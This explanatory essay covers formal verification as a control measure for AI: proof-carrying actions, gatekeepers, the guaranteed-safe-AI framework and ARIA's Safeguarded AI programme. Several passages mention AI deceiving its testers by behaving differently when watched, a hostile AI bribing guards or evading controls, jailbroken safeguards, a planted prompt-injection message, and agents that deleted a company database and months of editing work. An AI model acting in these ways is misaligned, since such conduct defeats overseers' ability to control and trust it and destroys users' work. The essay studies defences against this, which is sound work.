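# Formal verification of AI safety properties: when is a proof about an action cheaper to check than the action is to run?

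## What does it mean to prove that an AI's action is safe?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program or machine behaves as its designers require. It was developed for ordinary software and hardware, such as chip designs, compilers and the core of an operating system. Some researchers now want to extend it to AI systems that act on their own by making payments, running code or moving machinery. Under their proposal, an AI system would have to prove that an action is safe before taking it, and a simple program would check the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named one family of such approaches "guaranteed safe AI".

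The proposal relies on safety proofs being easier to check than to find, just as a sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. If they are, people could leave finding the proofs to an AI they do not trust and only do the checking themselves.

### A robot arm and a line it must not cross

*Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) works through a small example, the control program of an experimental robot arm for surgery at the base of the skull. The arm and the surgeon hold the tool together. The arm lets the tool move when the surgeon pushes, and the program has to keep the tool inside a zone that the surgeon marked before the operation. In the simplest version, the tool slides along a line and is inside the zone when its position p is at least zero.

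A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system or action must or must not do. For the arm it takes one line:

(p ≥ 0) → [ctrl] (p ≥ 0)

In words, if the tool starts inside the zone and the control program ctrl runs, the tool stays inside at every moment, however the surgeon pushes. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of".

This statement is about the position of a piece of steel, but a program only outputs numbers. Connecting the two requires a *world model*, a mathematical description of how actions change the part of the world that the specification is about. For the arm, the model is a rule for the tool's velocity, p′. In most of the zone p′ = g·f, where f is the surgeon's force and g is a positive constant. Within a distance D of the edge, if the surgeon is pushing towards it, the program slows the tool more the closer it gets, so that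 p′ = g·(p/D)·f. Without a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, we can verify only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, and most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes.

The short proof uses an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is p ≥ 0. Over any short stretch of time with a constant force, there are three cases. If the surgeon pushes away from the edge, p grows. If the surgeon pushes towards the edge from more than D away, the tool stays at least D away for as long as that rule applies. Inside the slow zone, the equation has the solution p(t) = p₀·e^(−ct), with c = g|f|/D, so p approaches zero without passing it. In all three cases, the tool never crosses the edge. Once an engineer supplies the invariant, a program called KeYmaera completes this proof automatically.

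A *proof certificate* is a written argument or mathematical object that a program can check to confirm that a specification holds. In *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, by Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), the certificate is a set of states within which a controller can always keep a machine. Fast but unverified software computes the set and a separate prover checks it, so a bug in the fast software can waste time but cannot get an invalid set accepted.

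A *proof checker* is a program that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules and accepts or rejects the whole proof. It does not have to find the proof. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean or Rocq, is larger software in which people and AI systems write definitions and proofs. It contains a small proof checker called the *kernel*. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks proofs, surrounded by elaborate automation that helps to write them.

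A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a false claim. Kouskoulas and colleagues trust KeYmaera because of an earlier proof that its rules of inference lead only to correct conclusions. Soundness is part of the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what people take it to mean. The arm's trusted base includes the placement of the boundary, the velocity rule, the checker, and the sensors and motors that are supposed to match the model. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) list the trusted base for a piece of software through which AI agents act. The list leaves out the AI but includes the safety policy, the correspondence between the model and the running program, the verifier and compiler, a small piece of connecting code, and the assumption that every outside effect passes through the software.

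### Testing and proof

A tester might push the arm gently, then hard, then at odd angles, perhaps a million times. If the tool stayed inside on every push, that would be good evidence about pushes like those. But force varies continuously, so a tester can never try every force. The proof covers every force because f can stand for any value.

The same robot's later history shows the difference in practice. Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) recount in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* that its designers had tried the arm on a cadaver. The tool stayed inside the boundary, but near the edge the arm resisted movement in every direction, including away from danger. The designers then wrote a second rule that cancelled only the part of the motion heading for the boundary. When Kouskoulas and colleagues tried to prove this rule safe for any number of boundaries,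 they found a counterexample. Where two boundary planes meet at an acute angle, the correction for one can push the tool through the other. The designers had noticed an irregularity in the calculation for acute angles but did not know whether it mattered. Kouskoulas and colleagues then designed a third rule and proved it safe for any finite number of planes at any angles.

A proof covers every case that the model allows, but the model may leave out something important. Kouskoulas and colleagues began with a version of the program that reacts instantly, and proved it safe for a single boundary. The real controller could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond, and in that time a fast-moving tool might cross the whole slow zone before the program did anything. The proof was correct, but it applied only to a controller with no delay, which nobody could build. A test on the physical arm includes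 the delay even if nobody has thought of it, which is one reason engineers still test systems they have proved safe.

Testing AI systems has further weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. They also worry that a system might recognise when it is being tested and behave differently, in which case more tests of the same kind would not help.

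### The network, the code or the single action

"Proving an AI safe" can refer to a proof about a neural network, code an AI has written, or a single action an AI agent proposes. These proofs differ greatly in difficulty and in what they establish.

Suppose that a neural network steers the surgical arm. A proof about the network would show that for every input in some range, its output stays within set limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), an early example of work in this direction, describes training a network to pull tissue aside in a simulated operation. Before the network was run, a verification tool was used to find the states in which it would take the instrument out of its safe workspace. A full proof would cover everything the network did until somebody retrained it. Showing what happens to the patient would again require a world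 model. Proofs about large language models are much harder, since nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text. Even *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), which argues that proof is the only path to controllable AI, describes the inner workings of language models as "far too messy" for easy verification.

Code is easier to verify. If an AI writes the arm's control program, the result is ordinary software, and the proof about it is the same whoever wrote it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes the ideal, in which an AI writes a program with its proof, a proof assistant checks the proof, and a compiler that has been proved correct turns the program into executable code. The user then has to trust only the specification and the checker. The proof covers every run of that program, but it is not evidence about the next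 program the AI writes or about what the AI would do if it controlled the arm directly.

One can also verify the software around an AI rather than the AI itself. Moon and Varshney assume the AI might request any action of the permitted types, and prove that the surrounding software allows only effects that comply with the policy. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) takes a similar approach with a wheeled robot. A verified monitor keeps the robot safe even when its driving software is unverified, provided that the physical assumptions hold and the robot receives collision-free plans.

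The claim about a single action is the narrowest. For the arm, it would be that this movement, from this position, keeps the tool inside the zone. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea to agents that use online tools. It builds on proof-carrying code, an older method in which a program arrives with a proof of its own safety. In the paper's example, an agent arranges a family's holiday. Spending must stay within 2,000 euros, the passport may go only to the designated consulate, and every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. A *gatekeeper* is a system that lets an AI's action through only if it accepts the proof. For each request, it works out the exact statement the agent has to prove, called the *obligation*. At one point, a planted message contains an instruction to send the passport to a different address. The obligation for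 that request is false, so a sound checker will accept no proof of it, and the gatekeeper blocks the request without needing to recognise the trick.

The proof doesn't show that the action is a good one. If a hotel paid the agent's owner a commission, the agent could book it as long as the rating was 7 or more, because the contract doesn't forbid that. The agent also needs a new proof for every request, whereas one proof about a program, found and checked once, covers all its runs. The effort needed to find and check each proof therefore matters much more when the proof is about an action.

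### Four costs

Writing the specification, finding the proof, checking it, and running the action each require their own time and computation, but people tend to treat these as one requirement when they argue about whether proof is practical.

Kouskoulas and colleagues remark that the property specified for the arm was simple and that the challenge was proving it. In other cases, the specification can be the harder part. For code written by AI, *Intent Formalization* (2026) identifies the main bottleneck as checking that a specification matches what the user meant, because only the user can settle that. Some requirements, such as that a hotel suit a family, can't be written as a formula at all. Ciliberto and colleagues handle this one by having both parties agree in advance on a procedure, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and accept its verdict as true. This makes the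 requirement enforceable, but the family still has to decide whether it trusts the procedure.

Finding the proof has historically taken the most effort. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that proving the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, a small operating-system kernel, correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. AI is now quickly reducing this effort. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes an AI coding agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in four days, when a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. Kleppmann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty will move to the specification.

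Checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one, but it can still take a while. The arm's final proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop needed about two minutes to check the two-dimensional version and 70 minutes for the three-dimensional one. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes. The comparison is loose because the machines were different and the checks were 13 years apart. But most of the arm's 70 minutes went on solving arithmetic that the proof script had left to the computer, so part of what counted as checking was really finding. How much computation a check takes therefore depends on how much of the search the certificate already records.

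There are two ways to measure what it takes to run an action, and one is computing time. By that measure, a proof about a single movement of the arm would take far too long, since the controller could sense and respond about 230,000 times in the 70 minutes the proof takes. The proof is worth the computing time only because one check covers every movement the arm will ever make. Computing time is the right measure when the action is a long calculation that someone else has done and the recipient wants to avoid repeating it.

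The other meaning is the harm an action does when nobody can undo it. A wrong cut at the base of the skull takes a fraction of a second and almost no computation. Software agents can also do such harm quickly. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent that destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that another agent erased months of editing work after getting access to the server that held it.

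A proof could not have saved computing time in those cases, but it could still have been worth having. If an unchecked action has a probability q of causing a loss H, and a proof would rule that loss out, the proof is worth having whenever the effort of finding and checking it, plus a share of the effort of writing the specification, is less than q × H. An hour of checking is little compared with months of work. But the proof would have helped only if someone had already written down the right rule, such as that no command may delete the last copy of a file.

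## Who wants AI actions to require proofs, and how would the requirement work?

In 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research proposed that any AI, however opaque, should have to supply a proof that its recommended action is safe. They wanted controls that would hold even against an AI that was hostile to its users and far more intelligent than them. Such an AI might bribe a guard, persuade an official or find a flaw in a lock, but it could not prove a false statement. Cheap, very reliable hardware would check the proof before the action was taken, so nobody would need to understand the proof or the AI's goals.

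Tegmark and Omohundro cite the checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, as evidence that checking a proof takes little compute. The checker is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is harder because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to manage this by splitting problems up. If there are 2ⁿ candidates of length n, a search for one proof of length 40 has about a trillion candidates, while two separate searches for proofs of length 20 have about two million in total.

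### Locks, drones and DNA machines

The checks would be built into physical devices. This "provably compliant hardware" could operate only within a formal rule, called a provable contract. Proposed examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that runs only programs carrying proofs. Further rules, called meta-contracts, would govern how people change the contracts, for instance by a specified voting procedure.

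Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate the idea with a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, pays a laboratory to make it, spreads it with drones and publicises the attack with social media bots. They would put a check at every stage. The design software would release only designs it could prove safe for humans, and the data centre would run only certified programs. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would not work without a proof of safety, and the bots would need proof that they were human.

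Some of these checks are more feasible than others. A short program can use coordinates to check whether a drone is inside a permitted area. To check whether a new virus is safe for humans, somebody would first have to put the relevant facts about human bodies into a world model. Several of the paper's other suggestions are of the easier kind. An AI program could have an expiry date or run only in certain places. A chip could need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, which a regulator could withhold to slow or stop an AI system. Such rules limit where and for how long an AI runs, but not what it does while it is running.

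Much of this hardware doesn't exist yet. Apple and Intel already build protected areas into their chips, and some devices erase their secret keys when they detect tampering. But Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors and a general theory of provably compliant hardware among the problems still to solve. Sensors matter because a drone that checks its position perfectly will still go astray if somebody feeds it a false position.

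In response to concerns about overhead, they say an operating system could remember which programs it had checked, so that it checks each proof only once. That works for programs, but helps much less with an agent that needs a new proof for every request.

They also argue that no other approach can guarantee control. Gödel's completeness theorem says that any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Since computers have a finite number of states, they conclude that a safety property with no proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find out how. This is right for a finite machine, because one could in principle list and examine every state it can reach. But a device with only 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some systems, such as the surgical arm, have a short proof that avoids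 the list, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists. A gatekeeper that requires proofs will therefore reject some safe actions because nobody can find a proof short enough to check.

Tegmark and Omohundro want the law to require proofs. They compare this to US drug regulation, where a company must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a medicine. Society would agree on the standards, and every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to block code that came without a proof. They would apply the requirement first to nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then to GPUs and the factories that make them.

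Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing has also proposed rules that an AI must prove it follows. Miyazono has since worked on tools for this, and co-wrote a 2025 description of software that helps people use AI to specify, write and verify code.

### The framework of "guaranteed safe AI"

Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with Dalrymple and 14 others, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper calls for a "quantitative safety guarantee", which could be a proof that a system never breaks its specification or, less strictly, a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does.

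People first decide how much risk they will accept, ideally through public deliberation, and write the decision down as a specification. Experts, probably with help from AI, then build a world model, which must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where the model is uncertain, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few. A verifier tries to show that the AI system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification in that model. If it succeeds, it produces a certificate that others can audit. Once the system is running, a monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. The AI can remain a black box throughout.

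Each of the three components comes in grades, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A black-box simulator trained on data | Human judges go by their intuitions | Improvised tests |
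| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts audit in full | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests that fill a template at random |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logical rules in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | A tool that adapts its attacks to the system's responses |
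| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Rules that AI assembles from parts and humans audit | A similar tool that also looks at the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | The same, concentrating first on likely failures |
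| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. For a formal proof, level 9 is enough, because a person who trusts the checker doesn't have to read the proof. The scales are separate, so a high grade on one can't make up for a low grade on another. For example, a level 9 proof about a level 1 simulator would be correct, but nobody would understand the simulator it describes.

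Engineers can mix grades in one system, for example by modelling its sensors very strictly and the people around it much more loosely. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model contain a set of things a person might do, without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds whichever of them the person does. This removes the need to predict human behaviour, but a larger set makes it harder to prove that anything is safe.

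The paper's examples are at very different stages. One is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the new program does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain types of security flaw, and the world model consists of the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Researchers have already met the first requirement for some simple kinds of program. Another example is a machine that synthesises DNA only when an AI can verify that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Verifying this requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. For a household robot, the specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", an English phrase, and most of the work is turning it into a formula. A later section discusses whether anyone can do this and how the framework's supporters answer doubters.

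### What happens when no proof turns up

A verifier can fail to find a proof because the action is dangerous, the proof is too hard to find, or time runs out. For these cases, Dalrymple and colleagues allow weaker guarantees, such as a risk estimate that becomes more accurate with more computing time. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must be verified again to keep running. A shorter period means the verification has to cover less of the future.

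Sometimes the gatekeeper can just block an action that has no proof. For example, a hotel booking can wait until the agent finds a proof or a human steps in. But a self-driving car can't switch off its controller on a motorway, so it needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state.

David Dalrymple, one of the paper's two lead authors, had already described one way of doing this in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the founding document of a British research programme. It borrows a design called the black-box simplex architecture, in which a complicated controller drives while a simple one stands by. Suppose that a car's AI starts to overtake. Before each small step of the manoeuvre, the verifier must show that the simple controller would still be very likely to bring the car to safety after that step. If the proof arrives in time, the car takes the step. If it doesn't, the simple controller takes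 over, and the previous step's proof has already shown that it can very likely recover. The backup's ability to recover is thus an invariant, and a missing proof ends the attempt to overtake instead of causing a crash.

This design requires a proof about literally every action. A car might have to find each proof within a fraction of a second. The design also requires a backup that is safe and simple enough to reason about. A car can usually brake, but a plane in mid-air has no backup that simple.

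### The original gatekeeper plan

Dalrymple was describing Safeguarded AI, a programme with a £59 million budget from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of speculative research. Dalrymple was the programme's first director and published its original plan in February 2024.

The plan used "gatekeeper" to mean a whole workflow. AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model and the specification, and humans would review every change. Other models, possibly much more capable than any human, would search for proofs, and a formally verified checker would examine them. Meanwhile, a training process would make the AI meant to do the actual job, such as balancing an electricity grid, easier to verify. People would deploy that AI only if the checker accepted a proof that, for every starting condition in the world model, the probability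 of an unsafe outcome stayed below an agreed limit.

Dalrymple gives a sample of such a limit. Slightly simplified, it is

P(the AI's actions harm someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 1/10,000

Because the AI's action is compared with doing nothing, the AI isn't blamed for a power cut that was coming anyway. But an AI that could easily have prevented the power cut, and didn't, would also pass.

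In this workflow, a single proof covers the whole system before anyone switches it on. Proofs before each action, as in the overtaking car, appear only as one possible technique. The work of producing the single proof is spread over every later action, as it was for the surgical arm. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect that, once people have good specifications and verification methods, they can reuse them for new AI systems with much less effort, whereas thorough testing has to start again for each system.

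A revised text of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) relaxed the standard of proof. It allowed the machine-learning part of the programme to also pursue estimates that become correct only in the limit of infinite computation, provided the method included adversarial training. This widened the target to levels 7 to 9 on the scale in the table.

Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections from sceptics. They said that nobody could formally specify safety in the real world, so one part would build a language and tools for doing so. They also said that verified AI would perform too poorly to compete, so a second part would train a controller to beat existing ones in simulation. Finally, they said that nobody would use verified AI, so a third part would deploy it in a real organisation. Candidate areas included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

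Dalrymple based this on a theory of international politics, in which the powers that develop advanced AI could agree to use it only inside systems with guarantees or could race ahead without them. In the revised text, the powers start out believing that the safe route needs 30 years of research and would yield 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI, so none of them gains from cooperating. If a successful programme convinced people that the figures were nearer 13 years and 6%, cooperation would become the rational choice for each power as long as the others cooperated too. The figures are illustrative assumptions, but under this theory the gatekeeper had to work and also change what governments and companies believed was possible, which is why ARIA wanted a public demonstration.

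### The change of course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million, about 30% of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning, but it cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and that many of the skills the £18 million was meant to produce now seemed likely to arrive without it. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. When this came up in conversation, ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

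The money went to the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. ARIA then dropped the next round of projects on physical systems such as grids and supply chains, though it let the existing ones finish, and turned to cybersecurity. It gives its reasons on the *Safeguarded AI* programme page. The projects were meant to show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI through a restricted channel that was much safer than an ordinary chatbot. That plan assumed developers might not make the riskiest models openly available, an assumption ARIA now considers false. A gatekeeper can stop only the actions that pass through it, and someone who wants to do harm with an openly available model will run it without a gatekeeper.

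Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, had helped run the programme from the beginning and succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her new thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, redirects the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't break into. The reasons it gives are that AI had progressed faster than expected and that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely".

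The tools part of the programme is now fully funded and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its researchers are developing a common mathematical language for very different kinds of system, databases in which many AI agents can build and check proofs in parallel, and ways for people to review the specifications. Some of the theory remains close to the 2024 plan. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active Oxford project, led by Alessandro Abate, on formally certifying AI agents that act in the world.

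In May 2026, ARIA issued a £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), small teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building a piece of security-critical software, with AI doing much of the proving. An independent "red team" that has watched the whole process then spends a week trying to break the software. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose a harder target. ARIA expected to give each team between £2.5 million and £3.5 million. By the autumn it was funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA still invites more teams to apply, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

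ARIA's call for proposals is still based on Tegmark and Omohundro's principle that people can use an AI's speed without trusting it. The 2024 plan was to verify an AI's behaviour in a power grid or a hospital. But the cybersecurity teams now mostly verify software, which an AI may have helped to write and which other AIs may attack. These proofs are easier because the world model can be largely a description of how computers process data.

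ARIA made the change without testing the gatekeeper. It cancelled the machine-learning award before anyone had spent it, and dropped the later projects on physical systems before they began. The programme did not establish whether a verified controller could outperform an ordinary one on a working grid, or whether a grid operator would trust it. Ammann still describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a later goal. The progress that led ARIA to cancel the award also helps the original idea in one respect, since better general-purpose models should be better at finding proofs.

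The change counts against the political half of the plan, because the director of the programme set up to build a consensus now thinks a consensus is less likely to come in time. Ammann also raises a doubt about the technical half. In principle, the AI that writes the proofs doesn't need to be trusted, but Ammann lists as an open question how far the benefits still depend on AI systems being reliable and well aligned. A checker can reject an invalid proof from a hostile AI, but it can't make the AI look for a valid one or detect when the AI has suggested a subtly useless specification.

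Without a consensus, a requirement for proofs would have to spread as individual regulators, companies and customers decided to rely on proofs produced by others. According to Ammann, a regulator has to know that the proof is about the system actually in use, and a company may want to show that its system meets a rule without revealing how the system works. Ammann suggests cryptography as a partial solution to both problems, though nobody has yet adapted it to proofs of this size and kind.

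## When is checking a proof cheaper than running the computation?

The time needed to check a proof depends mainly on the proof's length, so checking is faster than running when the proof is short compared with the run. A proof of a few lines can establish a fact about a program that would run for longer than the age of the universe, but some short statements have no proof short enough to fit on all the world's disks.

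### Some input or no input

Suppose a payment program reads a 300-bit message and then pays some bills. An auditor claims that some message makes it pay out more than 2,000 euros. Such a message is a short certificate for the claim, because anyone can run the program on it and check the total.

The developer claims that no message makes the program overspend. Showing that one message is harmless doesn't prove this, because another might still cause overspending. The obvious evidence would be a record of the program running on every message, but there are 2³⁰⁰ messages, which is too many to run.

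*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n³. "Does some message make this program overspend?" is in NP if the program itself finishes in polynomial time. *co-NP* is the class where every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this program safe on every message?" is in co-NP because one bad message proves that the answer is no. If the answer is yes, there may be no short certificate.

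Safety claims usually take this second form, since safety means that no input ever leads to harm. If NP and co-NP were the same class, every safe program of this kind would have a short certificate. Computer scientists generally believe the two differ. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) apply this belief to logical formulas in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*. A solution to a formula is trivial to check, but short certificates that a formula has no solution are unlikely to exist in the worst case.

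The worst-case qualification means that probably no kind of certificate is short for every safe program, but many safe programs can still have short proofs. The surgical arm had a short proof even though the surgeon could push with infinitely many different forces.

### A billion payments

Suppose an AI agent sends payment requests to a program that enforces a budget of 2,000 euros. The program starts with spent = 0 and repeats two lines a billion times:

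1. Receive a request to pay x euros, where x is at least 0.
2. If spent + x ≤ 2000, pay x and add it to spent. Otherwise, refuse.

The safety claim is that the program never pays out more than 2,000 euros in total. Running the program takes a billion steps and tests only one series of requests.

The proof uses the invariant spent ≤ 2000. At the start, spent is 0, so the invariant holds. Suppose it holds before some step. If the program refuses the request, spent stays the same. If the program pays, spent becomes spent + x, which the program has just checked is at most 2000. The invariant therefore holds after every step, for every series of requests.

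The proof would be no longer for a trillion steps, because every step follows the same rule and one argument covers them all. The proof also leaves out nearly everything about the run. It keeps a single fact about `spent` and omits its exact value, who asked for the money and why. Because of this abstraction, the proof doesn't show how much money is left at the end. Finding that out requires running the program or following the payments.

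On a real computer, a full proof also has to include in the invariant that spent equals the money paid out. Many machines do arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2⁶⁴. If spent is 500 and the agent asks for 2⁶⁴ − 100 euros, the machine computes the sum as 400 and approves the payment. The original invariant still holds, because spent is now 400, but spent no longer equals the money paid out. Anyone who tries to prove that equality will get stuck at this step and find the bug. Changing the test to x ≤ 2000 − spent fixes the program and allows the proof to be completed.

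### A billion hashes

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of bits that looks random. SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits. Suppose a company applies SHA-256 to a starting value, then to the result, and so on, a billion times in total. It then claims that the final value is y.

As with the payments, every step follows the same rule. But the claim is about an exact value, and each value depends on every bit of the one before it. No known shortcut gives the billionth value without computing the earlier ones, and there is no simpler fact to track instead.

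The company could supply all the intermediate values as a certificate, which would take up 32 gigabytes. The checker would apply the hash function to each value and compare the result with the next one. This takes a billion applications, the same as the original run, plus the time to read the file. With every millionth value from the certificate, a thousand computers could each check one stretch of the chain and finish in about a thousandth of the time, but together they would do as much work as the company did.

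Checking only a sample takes less computation but is not sound. If one of the thousand stretches is wrong, a checker that picks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Succinct arguments, which a later section explains, use cryptography to make such errors much harder to hide.

Other claims about the same billion steps are easy to prove. For example, the proof that every value is 256 bits long takes one line, because the function only produces 256-bit values. So the length of a proof depends on whether the claim follows from some simple fact that each step preserves, as well as on the length of the run.

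### One check for many runs

As with the surgical arm, a proof that covers enough runs can be worth checking even when the check takes longer than a single run. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, measured this for packet filters, which are small programs that decide whether an application wants each packet of data arriving from a network. A packet filter works fastest inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious program could corrupt the whole machine.

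Their method was proof-carrying code. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and whoever writes a filter sends it as machine code with a proof that it follows the policy. The policy for the filters allowed reading only from the packet and a small scratch area, and writing only to the scratch area. It also banned loops and protected certain registers.

The operating system derives the obligation, the formula that the proof must establish, from the code it has received. It works backwards from the last instruction and adds a condition for every memory access, such as that the address must be readable. It then checks that the attached proof establishes the formula. If an attacker changes the code, the formula will usually change too, and the old proof will fail the check. If the proof still passes, the altered code is also safe.

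Necula and Lee wrote four filters by hand and tested them on a 175 MHz computer.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 milliseconds |
| Internet packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 milliseconds |
| Packets between two given networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 milliseconds |
| Packets for one port (a numbered destination on a machine) | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 milliseconds |

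The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Once its proof passed the check, a filter could run at full speed with no further safety checks. The usual alternative was an interpreter that examined every memory access as it happened, which made filters about ten times slower.

If a check takes time C and each later run is faster by s, the time saved equals the checking time after C/s runs. The port filter reached that point after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with a filter in a safe programming language, and 28,000 compared with a method that inserts safety checks into the machine code. The network Necula and Lee recorded carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took under half a minute.

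These figures imply that the filter needed about 0.16 microseconds per packet, so checking its proof took as long as running it roughly 10,000 times. Checking a proof about only one packet would therefore not have been worthwhile. The figures also exclude the search for the proof, which took 5 to 10 seconds when it needed no human help. With the search included, the filter has to process between 3.5 and 7 million packets, or one to two hours of traffic, before it saves time over the interpreter. But the search runs on the machine of whoever wrote the filter, and only once, however many computers use the result.

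*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) presented the division of labour between the code's producer and its consumer as the method's main contribution. The producer can take as long as it likes over the proof and use computationally intensive analysis or human help, while the consumer needs only a small, fast checker.

Loops make the producer's work harder because each one needs an invariant. Necula and Lee also proved the safety of a 39-instruction routine that adds up the contents of a packet's header to detect errors. Checking the proof took 3.6 milliseconds, but they had to write the invariant by hand, which they saw as the main obstacle to finding proofs automatically. Necula's later example, a function that adds up the numbers in a list, was easier because the proof had to show only that the function never misread one type of data as another. A simple rule could therefore supply the invariant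 by recording the type of data in each register in use. The proof covers lists of any length.

Proofs can also grow very long for programs without loops. Each time a program chooses between two paths, the proof obligation can double, because it has to cover both. Forty choices in a row can produce about a trillion cases. If the producer states an invariant halfway through, the proof splits into two parts with about a million cases each. Tegmark and Omohundro use the same arithmetic to argue that AI could find long proofs by splitting them up. Here, splitting also shortens the proof that has to be checked.

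If a proof is too hard to find, the producer can change the program. For example, if the producer can't prove that an address always lies inside the packet, they can add an instruction that tests whether it does. This makes the proof easy but slows the program slightly. Necula and Lee never needed to do this for their filters.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Some true statements have no known structure that would make a proof short. In 2016, three researchers settled a question of this kind, for which the mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize: whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². For instance, 3, 4 and 5 must not all be in the same group.

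Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²), but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The first result has a short certificate, a list of the groups, which a computer can check in a second. The second has the same form as a safety claim because it rules out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible divisions.

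They turned the problem into a logical formula with a true-or-false variable for each number and two conditions for each triple. They then split it into a million smaller problems and gave these to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The search took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 cores. The proof filled almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 processor hours.

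Checking the proof was therefore faster than finding it, but only by a factor of about two. The saving is smaller for anyone who can't download the full 200-terabyte proof. Heule and colleagues also published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate, from which a computer can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 hours. Rebuilding and checking together take about 29,000 hours, not much less than the original search.

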